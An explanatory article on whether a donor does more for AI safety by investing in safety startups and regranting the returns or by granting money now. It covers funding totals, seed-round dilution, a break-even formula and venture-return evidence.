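# Investing in AI safety startups and reusing the returns, compared with granting the money now

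## What is the choice between an investment and a grant?

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Donors fund a good deal of it, mostly through grants, which are gifts of money to a person or organisation with no claim to repayment. Some of the work happens in startups, where a donor can instead buy equity, a share in the ownership of a company. Equity pays only if somebody buys the company, it lists on a stock market or it distributes dividends. The donor can then give the proceeds away or invest them again for the same purpose. This is called recycling, and it is the main attraction of investing, since the same dollar might pay for safety work more than once.

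The idea began outside AI. Anderson and Brown (2026), in *A grant isn’t always the right tool*, use the phrase "regenerative capital" for loans, equity and other charitable money that can come back, and note that only a small fraction of foundations invest this way. But startup shares can tie money up for years, many startups return little or nothing, and other safety work goes without funding in the meantime. Economists call that last loss the opportunity cost, meaning the good the money would have done in its best alternative use.

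### The field and its money

Most of the worry is about general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The report, which over 100 independent experts advised on, distinguishes risks that have already caused documented harm from risks that are less certain but could be severe. Donors in this field mostly care about the second kind, and many of them connect it with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

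Some AI safety researchers study alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intended. Others test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, draft policy or train newcomers. Nonprofits do much of this work. For example, Redwood Research, a technical lab, studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy, and Epoch AI tracks the progress of the technology. University groups do some of the work with money from foundations and governments. The big AI developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, also employ safety researchers and pay them out of company budgets, which are not included in the philanthropic totals below.

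Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor. It mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026.

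Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from a platform where people post projects and donors fund them in public, lists the other main funders too. The basis of each 2026 figure matters as much as the figure:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Its plan for catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation (owns a large stake in OpenAI) | $0 | $250M | Extrapolation from $130M+ of grants under preparation; no list published |
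| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to large donors) | $60M | $200M | Hiring material that Longview has since taken down |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30M | $100M | A stated maximum, which also covers other causes |
| Astralis Foundation (British nonprofit) | no figure | $100M | A target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (mainly Jaan Tallinn's money) | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations |

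Manifund's figures, including those for smaller funders, add up to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice, because Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants. They also include money that will go out later, such as part of Coefficient's $68 million for Epoch AI, which covers three years. Totals based on published grants will tend to be too low, because Coefficient's public database omits its largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution. An informal estimate that counts only nonprofits, and leaves out some that could be considered AI safety organisations, comes to about $1.6 billion for 2026.

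The total depends even more on the definition of "AI safety" than on the bookkeeping. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models future giving to AI safety in a strict sense and starts from $220 million for 2025, less than half of Manifund's sum for the same year.

*Grantmaking for AI safety*, from the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, gives a best guess of under $5 billion for all AI safety funding through mid-2026. Coefficient, the main funder of 80,000 Hours, had given a little over $6 billion to all causes, and more than half of that went to causes other than AI safety, so it had given at most about $3 billion to AI safety. An earlier estimate was that Coefficient supplied well over half of the field's money through 2024. If its share was 60%, the field's total was at most about $5 billion. Manifund's separate database, Trace, had found $3.5 billion by November 2026,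 which is consistent with that estimate, although Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some funders' totals are Manifund's own guesses.

AI safety funding is small but growing very fast, up from around $9 million in 2017 by 80,000 Hours' count. It may soon grow faster, as Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. A gift of $1 million is already less than a thousandth of a year's funding on either of the 2026 counts.

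### How a grant works

Grantmakers, who decide where a funder's money goes, spend much of their time looking for projects. They go to conferences, publish calls for proposals, and sometimes look for someone to found an organisation they think should exist. They then judge how much good a project would do if it went well, and whether the team could make it go well. In some areas of charity they base this judgement partly on a cost-effectiveness calculation, but 80,000 Hours reports that in AI safety they rely more on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the record of similar grants.

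The funder may attach conditions, such as limiting the money to one project or promising more if the recipient reaches a milestone. The two sides then keep in touch, anywhere from once a year to every other week.

Grants can be made quickly. BlueDot decides on grants of up to $20,000 in five days on average. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

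Once the recipient has spent a grant, the donor has nothing to sell. If the project is very successful, the field benefits, but the donor receives no financial return.

### How a seed investment works

A venture capitalist, who buys shares in young companies on behalf of other investors, makes much the same bet on an idea and a team as a grantmaker does, but owns shares afterwards. An example with invented numbers shows the difference this makes.

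Suppose a startup raises $3 million in its seed round, the first substantial sale of shares to outsiders. One donor invests $1 million of that. She and the founders agree to value the company at $15 million, including the new money, so she gets one fifteenth of the company, or 6.7%.

The company spends the money and needs more, so it sells new shares to new investors. Existing shareholders then own a smaller percentage of the company, which is called dilution. If a second round brings in $10 million for 20% of the company and a third brings in $30 million for another 20%, the donor's stake shrinks from 6.7% to about 4.3% (6.7% × 0.8 × 0.8). Dilution by itself has not made her poorer, because the third round values the whole company at $150 million, which makes her stake worth about $6.4 million.

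But she cannot give away the $6.4 million yet, because it is only a value on paper. Shares in a private company have very little liquidity, which means they are hard to turn into cash quickly without a large loss. She has to wait for an exit, an event that turns the shares into money, usually a sale of the company or a stock market listing. Even after a listing she may have to wait longer, because there is often a lock-up, a period when existing shareholders may not sell.

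How much she then gets depends on the price and also on the small print. Investors in startups usually hold preferred shares, which let them choose between taking their original money back first and taking their percentage of the whole. If the later investors also rank ahead of the earlier ones, the example works out like this, before tax:

| Outcome | The donor receives | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
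| Sale for $300 million | $12.8 million | 12.8x |
| Sale for $100 million | $3.7 million | 3.7x |
| Sale for $40 million | nothing | 0x |
| The company closes with no assets left | nothing | 0x |

The multiple is the money returned divided by the money invested. In the $100 million sale, the third-round investors take back their $30 million because a fifth of the price would be only $20 million, and the donor shares in the remaining $70 million. In the $40 million sale, the second- and third-round investors are owed the $40 million they invested between them, which is the entire price. The donor loses her whole investment, even though the company sold for more than twice what it was worth when she bought her shares.

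### What safety startups do

The most familiar kind of AI safety startup sells tools and security products, such as software that filters a chatbot's inputs and outputs, monitors what an AI agent does inside a firm's systems, or protects a model from attack. Its customers are ordinary businesses, so it resembles a normal software investment more than other safety startups do. It is unclear whether these products reduce the severe risks the donor cares about or only the everyday ones that customers will pay to avoid.

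Testing and auditing companies examine models for dangerous behaviour on behalf of developers, buyers or governments. Their work addresses the severe risks more directly, but they may have few possible customers, and an auditor paid by the developer it audits has a reason to be lenient.

Research companies hope to discover better ways of understanding or aligning AI and to earn money from the results. The largest example is Anthropic, which was founded with an explicit safety mission and now sells some of the most capable models in the world. People argue about this kind of company because a business that sells frontier AI may speed up the development of the technology it set out to make safe.

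A donor wants any of these investments to produce a direct effect as well as money. The direct effect is the safety benefit that the investment itself causes, apart from any money it returns, and it can be large, negligible or negative.

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, now invests in AI safety startups mainly for the direct effect of their work. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that some of the most important safety work happens at for-profit companies, and Coefficient wants to support it. By default, Coefficient gives the shares straight to the foundation, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies that its policy work might affect. Any returns will therefore buy bed nets rather than fund more AI safety work. Manifund reports that Coefficient expects these investments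 to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

### A donor with $1 million

Suppose the donor from the seed round has not yet invested. She is a private individual with $1 million that she has decided to use to reduce the risks of advanced AI. She wants none of it back for herself, and whatever it earns will go to the same purpose. The tax treatment would differ if she gave through a foundation or a donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which she recommends grants later. She has three options.

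- **(a) Grant the money now.** She could give it all to one organisation or spread it widely. In July 2026 a new programme called grantmaking.ai finished distributing exactly this sum: Manifund records 33 grants, averaging about $30,000, from 581 applications. Reviewers had endorsed 91 of those, so a second million would not have lacked for candidates.
- **(b) Buy shares in a safety startup and give the proceeds later.** Her money would count for something at this stage. Coefficient's own call for founders of new safety organisations puts the earliest tier of funding at $200,000 to $2 million. It would also leave her dependent on one company, or on a handful.
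- **(c) Hold ordinary investments and give later.** She could buy an index fund, which owns a small piece of every company in a stock market index, and sell it whenever she saw a good use for the money.

Option (c), the index fund, has nothing to do with AI safety until she sells, and people who compare startups with grants tend to forget it. It belongs in the comparison because other investments grow too. A startup that returns 2x after ten years would double the money she can give, but an index fund growing at 7% a year would turn her $1 million into $1.97 million over the same period, with much less risk of losing everything and the freedom to change her mind in any year. For (b) to beat (c), the startup has to earn more than the fund or do enough good directly to make up the difference.

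The comparison of (c) with (a) is only about waiting. It depends on the marginal value of a safety dollar, which is how much one more dollar given to AI safety achieves at a given date. If that value halves while her money doubles, she gains nothing by waiting. Coefficient Giving believes the value is falling. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years". This is one funder's judgement, given without a measurement as a reason for its own hurry. If it is right, it is a full argument against the index fund but only a partial one against the startup, which would start spending her $1 million on salaries this year.

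## What must be true for reused returns to beat a grant today?

Recycling appeals to donors because it could use the same money more than once, and its supporters add that it would give better funders control of that money. Venture capitalists who choose well have more to invest next time. A donor who makes an excellent early grant gets little beyond a reputation for it, and Manifund (2026) argues that reputation is too weak a link between good giving and later influence. Investors also move quickly because a promising startup may fill its round without them, while donors often wait in the hope that somebody else will pay, which Manifund calls "funder chicken".

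A profitable company also stops needing donors. In a Manifund essay on whether founders should set up nonprofits or companies, Carol, its main author, points out that a nonprofit can charge customers but cannot sell shares, so it is hard for it to grow large. A company can raise money from investors, reinvest its revenue and keep growing without a grantmaker's approval. Carol doubts that the number of human grantmakers can grow a hundredfold along with the field's funding. Much of that funding came from companies. Dustin Moskovitz made his fortune by co-founding one, and the next wave will come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Today's safety founders could fund the next generation of organisations in the same way.

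The money would also be new to the field. If a large software company buys a safety startup, some of the buyer's cash goes to a donor who will spend it on safety.

In the best case for reusing returns, a donor with good judgement invests in a company that does as much for safety as a nonprofit would. Outside investors pay for its growth, revenue from customers covers its running costs, and eight years later the donor has several million dollars to give away. If donors could rely on all of that, it would be hard to justify a grant to anyone who could start a company instead.

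### The test

They can't rely on it, so the donor needs a way to tell how much can go wrong before the grant becomes the better choice. Count the good that a dollar granted today does as 1. This is an average over the best grants she can find, since early grants are a gamble too. EA Funds, which is launching a fund for early-stage AI projects, expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few big successes to pay for the rest. Investing does better only if enough of the following goes well:

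- The startup's own work has to help. Its direct effect, *d*, is 1 if a dollar does as much good in the startup as in a grant. It can be higher, if a little early money gets a very useful company going, or negative, if the company speeds up dangerous AI. It is close to 0 if other investors would have put up the same money anyway.
- The shares have to pay. *M* is the multiple they return.
- Tax must not take too much. *t* is the share of the proceeds lost to tax. It is a share of everything she receives, so if she triples her money and pays 20% on the profit, she loses 40 cents out of $3 and *t* is about 0.13.
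- She has to go through with it. *r* is the share of the remaining money that she really does give again for the same purpose. She may change her mind, or die, or decide that she would like a bigger house.
- The money still has to be useful. *v* is the value of a safety dollar at exit relative to today, so it is 0.5 if a dollar then does half as much good as a dollar now.

Investing wins if

d + E[M × (1 − t) × r × v] > 1

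where E means the expected value, the average over everything that might happen, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

Suppose M averages 3 after eight years, which is about 14.7% a year. The donor pays no tax and gives away 80% of the proceeds, and by then a safety dollar does 30% as much good as it does today. The returned money is worth 3 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.72, so it does 72% as much good as granting the original sum today. For the investment to beat the grant, d has to exceed 0.28, which means her $1 million has to do more for safety inside the startup than $280,000 of grants would.

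These numbers are only an illustration, and startups' actual returns are an empirical matter. But the answer can easily change. If v were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the returned money alone would be worth 1.2, and she should invest even in a startup whose work is useless.

The value of d depends mostly on whether the startup would have found the money elsewhere. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder whose money funds many safety grants, put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, partly to "displace money that doesn't care", as he told Semafor in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. But if an investor only displaces other investors, d is just the difference between having her as a shareholder and having them. Tallinn now thinks his plan to steer AI companies towards safety failed.

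Some investors need a much higher d than 0.28. By default, the returns on Coefficient Giving's startup shares will fund bed nets, so r is 0. Unless Coefficient counts the bed nets as part of the benefit, those investments beat safety grants only if d is above 1.

### Returns have to arrive when money is useful

The example multiplied an average M by an average v, which is only correct if the two are unrelated. If they move together, the donor has to calculate the whole product for each possible outcome and then take the average, and the result can be very different.

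Suppose the startup has a 10% chance of returning 30x and otherwise returns nothing, so M still averages 3. She again pays no tax and gives away 80%. In each row below v also averages 0.3, to within rounding:

| How v relates to the startup's success | v if the startup succeeds | v if it fails | Worth of the returned money | d must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
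| Lower when it succeeds | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Higher when it succeeds | 0.6 | 0.27 | 1.44 | −0.44 |

If the startup fails, she has nothing to give, so all that matters is what a safety dollar can do in a world where the startup has made her rich. If she gets back a hundred times her money after AI has escaped human control, or after somebody has solved the problem, v is 0 and so is the product.

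There are good reasons to expect the relation to be unfavourable. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, an essay for shareholders of the leading AI companies, points out that their shares do best when AI advances fastest, which is also when there is least time left to spend the money. Other donors hold similar shares. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* describes a donor whose $1 billion would be half of this year's philanthropic funding. If she waits and her money grows tenfold, so will the $100 billion a year that other donors have waiting in AI stocks, and her $10 billion will be about 1% of the total. If her impact depends on her share of the funding, she will lose most of that impact by waiting.

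But the relation could also be favourable. An investor may deliberately hold assets that rise when a problem gets worse, so that she has the most money when it is most needed. This is called mission hedging, and it is one reason to own AI shares. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that investments could plausibly return 10x to 100x. They also suggest that most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress, because donors could then buy the labour of AI researchers directly. They think this case is much weaker for small donors. Trammell (2020) formally models when to give, allowing interest rates and the cost of doing good to vary together.

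Most of this debate is about the big AI companies. A small safety startup depends less on the speed of AI progress, but probably still depends on it somewhat, since a firm that sells monitoring for AI agents will do best when many agents are in use.

### The break-even rule

If the startup's work has no direct effect (d = 0), the donor gives everything away (r = 1) and there is no tax, investing beats a grant today when M × v is above 1.

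If the investment grows at a yearly rate g for n years, then M = (1 + g)^n. If a donor needs a fraction k more money each year to do the same amount of good, then v = 1/(1 + k)^n. Mv is therefore ((1 + g)/(1 + k))^n, which is above 1 only if g is larger than k. So however many years the donor waits, investing does more good than granting now only if the yearly return exceeds the yearly increase in the money needed to do the same good.

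To beat a grant today, an investment must grow faster than the amount of money needed to do the same good. In the earlier example, v drops to 0.3 over eight years, a loss of 14.0% a year, so doing the same good takes 16.2% more money each year. An investment that earns 14.7% a year therefore falls behind, even though its return is higher than 14.0%. It triples over the eight years but does only 0.9 times as much good as a grant today (3 × 0.3 = 0.9). If the donor gives only 80% of the proceeds, she needs a return of about 19.5% a year to match the grant.

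If k is 0, however, any positive return is enough, which can mean waiting forever. Dorf on Law's *When Does Charity Do the Most Good?* (2016) describes a foundation with $100 million that can relieve a patient's symptoms for a year for $100, a price that stays constant in real terms. Its investments earn 3% a year above inflation, so it can treat a million people now or two million if it waits 24 years. The rule only compares two dates and doesn't find the best one. After 24 years the same reasoning favours waiting again, so the foundation never treats anybody.

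Nobody has measured k for AI safety. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, an essay in favour of investing first and giving later, concedes that there is no simple model or empirical finding that shows how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. Donors therefore have to use their judgement, and people disagree even about whether k is positive.

Around 2020, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, expected it to be negative. It asked whether a donor who wanted long-term impact should give $1 million now or hold it in an index fund for ten years. It multiplied the financial return by two factors much like r and v, and estimated that waiting would do nine times as much good on average. Its 90% interval ran from 0.1 to almost 40 times as much good, and it gave waiting only a 70% chance of being better. The high average came mainly from the possibility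 that researchers would discover far better ways to give. Founders Pledge wasn't looking at AI safety in particular, and some of the experts it surveyed disagreed. It also conceded that growth in the number of donors might outweigh the benefit of what researchers learn.

A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* uses made-up numbers to combine urgency and learning in one estimate. The commenter values $1 for a favourite project today as much as $1.70 for it a year from now, and so would need a 70% return to justify waiting. But a better project may turn up within the year, and being able to switch to it lowers the required return to 40%, which is still far more than an index fund earns.

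### What a second round adds

After eight years the donor can invest the proceeds in another startup instead of granting them. Let q be the worth of the returned money, 0.72 in the example. If the second startup does as well as the first, and safety dollars keep losing value at the same rate, investing the proceeds is worth q × (d + q), while granting them is worth q. Reinvesting is therefore better only if d + q is above 1. The first investment had to meet the same condition, so repeating an investment that fails it doesn't make it worthwhile.

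With d = 0.4, a second round raises the total from 1.12 to 1.21. With d = 0.2, it lowers the total from 0.92 to 0.86. With d = 0, the total falls from 0.72 to 0.52, even though the donor then has $5.76 million to give away. In that last case the money did no good inside the startups, so she has used it only once, sixteen years later than if she had granted it today.

Those extra years are themselves a risk. If she starts at the end of 2026, she makes her final grants at the end of 2042. If transformative AI has arrived by then and safety grants can no longer change anything, she loses everything the first round earned. She doesn't have to decide now, though. When the first startup pays out, she can look at what safety money is achieving and stop reinvesting if its value is falling too fast.

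### Grants can compound too

The benefits of a grant can also grow over time, and a comparison with investing should count that growth. A researcher trained with a grant may later supervise others, and an organisation that starts a year earlier can be bigger by the time large funders appear. GiveWell (2007), a charity evaluator, asked why foundations save so much when the good from spending now probably multiplies at a much higher rate than the market return. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* applies the point to AI safety and adds that early policy successes help bring about bigger ones, as the limited US Civil Rights Act of 1957 did with the far stronger acts of 1964 and 1965.

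The value of 1 assigned to a dollar granted today should include all of this growth, and leaving it out can reverse the answer. Suppose a granted dollar does 0.4 of its good immediately and 0.6 later, through the people it trained. A dollar that arrives in eight years does 0.3 and has no time to do more. A donor who overlooks the later effects will compare 0.3 with 0.4, set v at 0.75, and conclude that the returned money is worth 3 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.8. Comparing 0.3 with the full 1 instead sets v at 0.3, so the returned money is worth 3 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.72, as before.

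*Giving now vs later* points out that the benefits of a grant may at first grow faster than money in a bank account, but that they spread to more and more people until they grow no faster than the world economy. This is a serious objection to giving early if the donor's horizon is a century, but it matters much less if most of the danger from AI lies in the next ten or twenty years, because the fast early growth is then most of what counts.

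Manifund has tried to estimate this growth. Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how the internal structure of AI models develops during training, raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 from people to whom Manifund had given grantmaking budgets. In 2026 it merged into Resolution, which has the $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that grant, or $32 million, and calculates that the 2023 donors would have made 53 times their money if Timaeus had been a startup.

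That figure overstates even the financial return, because it leaves out dilution. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself in each of the three following years, the early donors' return would have been about 27x. The figure also measures money raised rather than good done. Coefficient would have spent the $32 million on something else, so the early donors deserve credit only for the improvement over that alternative. If Resolution is 10% better than Coefficient's next-best option, the improvement is worth $3.2 million, about five times what Timaeus raised in 2023. Manifund thinks this could be the best AI safety grant of its year, so it should be compared with the most successful startup of 2023, not an average one.

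An influx of money into AI safety may make early grants like this one more valuable and returned money less so. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), everyone expects a lot of Anthropic and OpenAI money to reach AI safety soon, but good opportunities are lacking, and small grants can create them. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* similarly expects money to reach philanthropy in general faster than anyone can absorb it. If so, a donor who helps start a good organisation now gives later donors somewhere to put their millions, while one who waits eight years to give millions of her own will be among those looking for a place to put them.

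The Timaeus donors did not get any money back. *Impact markets made concrete*, a proposal from Manifund, would change this by letting nonprofits sell "impact equity", a notional share in the good they do. Early donors could sell their equity to later ones and use the proceeds for new grants. So far there is only a demonstration with five organisations, in which a $343,000 grant in 2022 to MATS, a research training programme, would now be worth over $4 million. Critics replied that this valuation tracks how much an organisation raises later, and that a funder who predicts other funders well hasn't necessarily found the best projects. One also asked why a later donor would pay an earlier one rather than give the money straight to the project. Even if such a market worked, it would only move money between donors, while the buyer of a startup brings in money that was not going to charity.

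## What do early-stage startups return to their investors?

The examples so far assumed that startup shares return 3x on average after eight years. American venture funds have done about that well over the last decade but worse over the last 25 years, and many investors earn less than the average. Most startup investments lose money, and a very small number of winners make up for the losses.

### Most investments lose money

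Correlation Ventures, a venture capital firm, collected the results of more than 21,000 financings from 2004 to 2013. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine 2014) reports that 65% of them returned less than investors had put in. Only 10% returned 5x or more, including the 4% that returned 10x or more. Levine, like many venture capitalists, had previously described a typical portfolio as one third failures, one third investments that return the original money, and one third successes.

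A rerun of the analysis five years later, reported in *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (Levine, 2019), found similar results despite a strong stock market. Almost two thirds of the previous decade's financings had lost money, and fewer than 4% had returned 10x. Both sets of figures count financings, so a company that raised money four times appears four times. Neither set shows seed rounds separately.

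Angel investors, private individuals who put their own money into young companies, are closer to the donor's position. The best data on them come from Norway, where tax records cover every share purchase by an individual in a private firm, including those that ended in bankruptcy. *Are Some Angels Better than Others?* (Karlsen, Kisseleva and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to follow 76,338 angels from 2003 to 2018. Of the investments that had ended, more than a third were total losses and only about a quarter returned more than the angel had paid. The average return was about 2 times the amount invested, while the top 10% of investments returned more than 3 times and the top 1% more than 50 times.

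Few of these firms resemble an AI startup. The sample includes nearly every kind of new company outside finance and real estate, and the median angel invested only about $8,000 in total. *Tracking Angel Returns* (Wiltbank and Brooks, 2016), which follows up a 2007 survey by Wiltbank and Boeker, reports better returns. Angels' exits returned an average of 2.5x over 4.5 years, or 22% a year, although 70% of exits lost money and 10% of exits produced 85% of the cash. But Karlsen and colleagues warn that successful investors are more willing to answer surveys, and that samples of wealthy or experienced angels probably overstate what angels in general earn.

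If the average return is 2x instead of 3x, the returned money is worth 0.48 instead of 0.72 on the earlier assumptions. The startup's direct effect then has to exceed 0.52, instead of 0.28, to pass the donor's test.

### A few winners supply the average

The top 1% of Norwegian investments returned more than 50x each, so they contributed at least 0.5x to an average of about 2x, or at least a quarter of all the money returned. *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns* (Koh and Othman, 2020) cites a similar finding from Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests in venture funds. Across more than 7,000 investments between 1985 and 2014, the 6% that returned at least 10x produced 60% of the total returns.

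Statisticians often describe results like these with a power law. For large multiples, the chance that an investment returns more than x is

P(M > x) = C × x^(−a)

where C is a constant and a determines how fast the chance shrinks. If a is 1, a 20x return is half as likely as a 10x return, and a 40x return is half as likely again. Human height is nothing like this: nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, but startup returns a hundred times the average do occur.

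Two points on the curve give a rough estimate of *a*. In the Norwegian data, 10% of investments returned more than 3x and 1% more than 50x, which makes *a* about 0.8. In Correlation's data, 10% returned at least 5x and 4% at least 10x, which makes *a* about 1.3.

The difference matters because the theoretical average is infinite when a is 1 or less. No real company can return an infinite amount, but the average of a sample then tends to keep rising as the sample grows, because larger samples contain larger winners. Koh and Othman think early-stage investing may be like this. If they are right, any measured average depends heavily on whether the sample includes one enormous success, so donors have reason to distrust precise estimates of the average return.

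### What can a donor expect from 5, 20 or 100 investments?

Suppose 1 startup in 100 returns 100x and the other 99 return 1x on average. The overall average is then 1.99x, close to the Norwegian figure. A donor who splits her money equally among n randomly chosen startups has a 0.99^n chance of picking no 100x startup, if the startups succeed or fail independently.

| Investments | Chance of no 100x winner | Average multiple with no winner | Average multiple with exactly one |
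|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 1x | 20.8x |
| 20 | 82% | 1x | 6.0x |
| 100 | 37% | 1x | 2.0x |

All three portfolios have the same expected return of 1.99x, but a donor with 5 or 20 investments will probably own no winner. The average is that high because of the donors who do own one. A donor needs 69 investments for a 50% chance of owning a winner and 230 for a 90% chance. The 1x in the table is also an average, and a donor with five startups could easily lose nearly everything.

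One winner in 100 is also a generous assumption. If the power law fitted to the Norwegian data still holds at higher returns, about 1 investment in 180 returns 100x. The same calculation with Correlation's data gives about 1 in 500. At 1 in 180, a donor with 20 investments has an 89% chance of having no 100x return.

A 95% chance of no big winner means a donor will probably have little to reuse, but it is not by itself a reason to grant the money instead. Those odds should alarm someone saving for retirement. They matter less to a donor, because her money is a tiny part of the field's funding and her tenth million will buy about as much safety work as her first. She can therefore judge the investment by its expected value, which is the same in every row of the table.

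As expected, real investors who made more investments were more likely to be in profit. Koh and Othman examined 10,665 investors on AngelList, a platform for investing in startups. Almost 90% of those with 90 or more investments were in profit, against fewer than half of those with three or fewer. The median investor with at most five investments had earned 0% a year. These profits were mostly on paper. AngelList also had an interest in the result, because it sells a fund that spreads money across many startups. Koh and Othman acknowledge that better investors may simply make more investments.

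Othman (2019) went further and argued that seed investors would do best to back every credible deal. Othman has since published a piece called *The Impossibility of “Indexing” Seed*. The strategy is hard to apply to AI safety. Spreading $1 million over 100 companies means cheques of $10,000, which a founder raising $3 million may consider too small to be worth accepting. A donor may also not find 100 safety startups worth backing.

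The safety startups she finds will also tend to succeed or fail together. If large firms stop buying tools to monitor AI agents, or if the big AI developers start giving such tools away, many of these startups will suffer in the same year. *Beyond Picking Winners* (Liang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) simulated portfolios of startups whose outcomes were correlated. The correlation left the expected outcome unchanged but made extreme results more likely. Twenty safety startups therefore give less protection against a bad result than twenty unrelated startups.

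### Venture funds and the stock market

A donor who can't assemble a large portfolio can buy a share of a venture fund, which assembles one for a fee. Levine calculated that a $100 million fund making 20 investments with exactly Correlation's average results would grow to about $206 million before fees, or roughly 10% a year. Almost half of that total would come from an average of 0.8 companies, so a real fund could end up with no company that successful and return much less.

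The fees are large. Suppose the fund charges 2% of the $100 million every year for ten years and keeps 20% of the profit. It then has only $80 million to invest, which grows to $165 million at the same rate. The managers take 20% of the $65 million profit, which leaves the investors with $152 million. The fees therefore reduce a gross multiple of 2.1x to a net multiple of 1.5x.

*How Do Private Equity Investments Perform Compared to Public Equity?* (Harris, Jenkinson and Kaplan, 2015) measures the after-fee returns of 1,085 North American venture funds formed between 1984 and 2010, using cash flows supplied by their institutional investors. For each fund, it calculates how much an investor would have had by putting the same money into the S&P 500 on the same dates. The average fund left its investors with 23% more than the index would have, while the median fund left them with 13% less.

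Returns depended heavily on when a fund was formed, and even more on which fund an investor chose. Funds formed during most of the 1990s beat the stock market by a wide margin, while those formed from 1999 to 2002 did badly. Among funds formed from 1994 onwards, the best quarter of funds returned 3.29 times the index and the worst quarter 0.45 times. An investor spread evenly over all of them would have got 1.46 times the index, but only 0.85 times without the best quarter.

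More recent figures come from Cambridge Associates' *Index and Selected Benchmark Statistics* (2026), which pools 2,836 American venture funds as if they were a single fund. The table shows yearly returns after fees up to 31 March 2026, next to what the same cash flows would have earned in shares:

| Period | Venture funds | World stock index | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7.4% | 10.6% | 11.6% |
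| 10 years | 16.0% | 12.0% | 17.2% |
| 15 years | 15.6% | 10.1% | 15.8% |
| 20 years | 13.0% | 8.7% | 13.0% |
| 25 years | 9.0% | 8.9% | 12.1% |

Venture funds beat world stocks over 10, 15 and 20 years, but never clearly beat the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy index that anyone can buy cheaply. Eight years at venture's ten-year return of 16.0% a year would multiply an investment by 3.3, while eight years at its 25-year return of 9.0% would multiply it by 2.0. The assumption of 3x is reasonable if the next eight years resemble the last ten, and optimistic if they resemble the last 25. Even the ten-year return is just short of the 16.2% a year needed to break even in the earlier example, so a donor who accepts that example's assumptions also needs the investment to have some direct effect.

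Donors also can't easily buy a pooled return. The Kauffman Foundation, a charity, reviewed twenty years of its own investments in nearly 100 venture funds, including some very well-known ones. It found that only twenty had beaten the public market by more than 3% a year, and half of those had begun investing before 1995. Results are also uneven among individual venture capitalists. Jackson and Strebulaev (2026), in *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, studied over 100,000 people at American venture firms and found that 5% of them generated 90% of the investment profits.

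Some of this is luck, but probably not all of it. Karlsen and colleagues attribute about 40% of the variation in angels' returns to lasting differences between the angels. The better ones tend to sit on the startup's board and have experience in its industry. Investors who already knew the founders also earned much more than other investors in the same firm.

This is encouraging for a donor who has worked in AI safety for years and knows the people starting companies. It is less encouraging for a donor whose only advantage is wealth, because wealthier angels chose slightly better firms but earned less than the other investors in those firms. Karlsen and colleagues suggest that wealthier angels may be investing partly for reasons other than money. A donor who buys shares because she likes the mission could earn less for the same reason.

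### Why reported returns look too good

Researchers usually learn what a private company is worth only when it raises money, is sold or lists on a stock market. These events happen more often when a company is doing well, so an average of the recorded returns leaves out many poor returns, an error called survivorship bias. Cochrane (2005), in *The risk and return of venture capital*, gives an extreme example. If every company went public as soon as its value had grown tenfold, every recorded return would be tenfold, however badly the companies that had not gone public were doing.

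Cochrane had data on 16,613 financing rounds at 7,765 companies between 1987 and June 2000. The investments with a known sale or listing price had gained 698% on average. But nearly half the rounds belonged to companies that were still private, so Cochrane had to estimate their performance from how quickly companies exit or fail. Most companies would soon go public if the typical one gained value quickly, or close if it lost value quickly. Both happen slowly, so the typical growth rate must be modest and the spread around it very wide.

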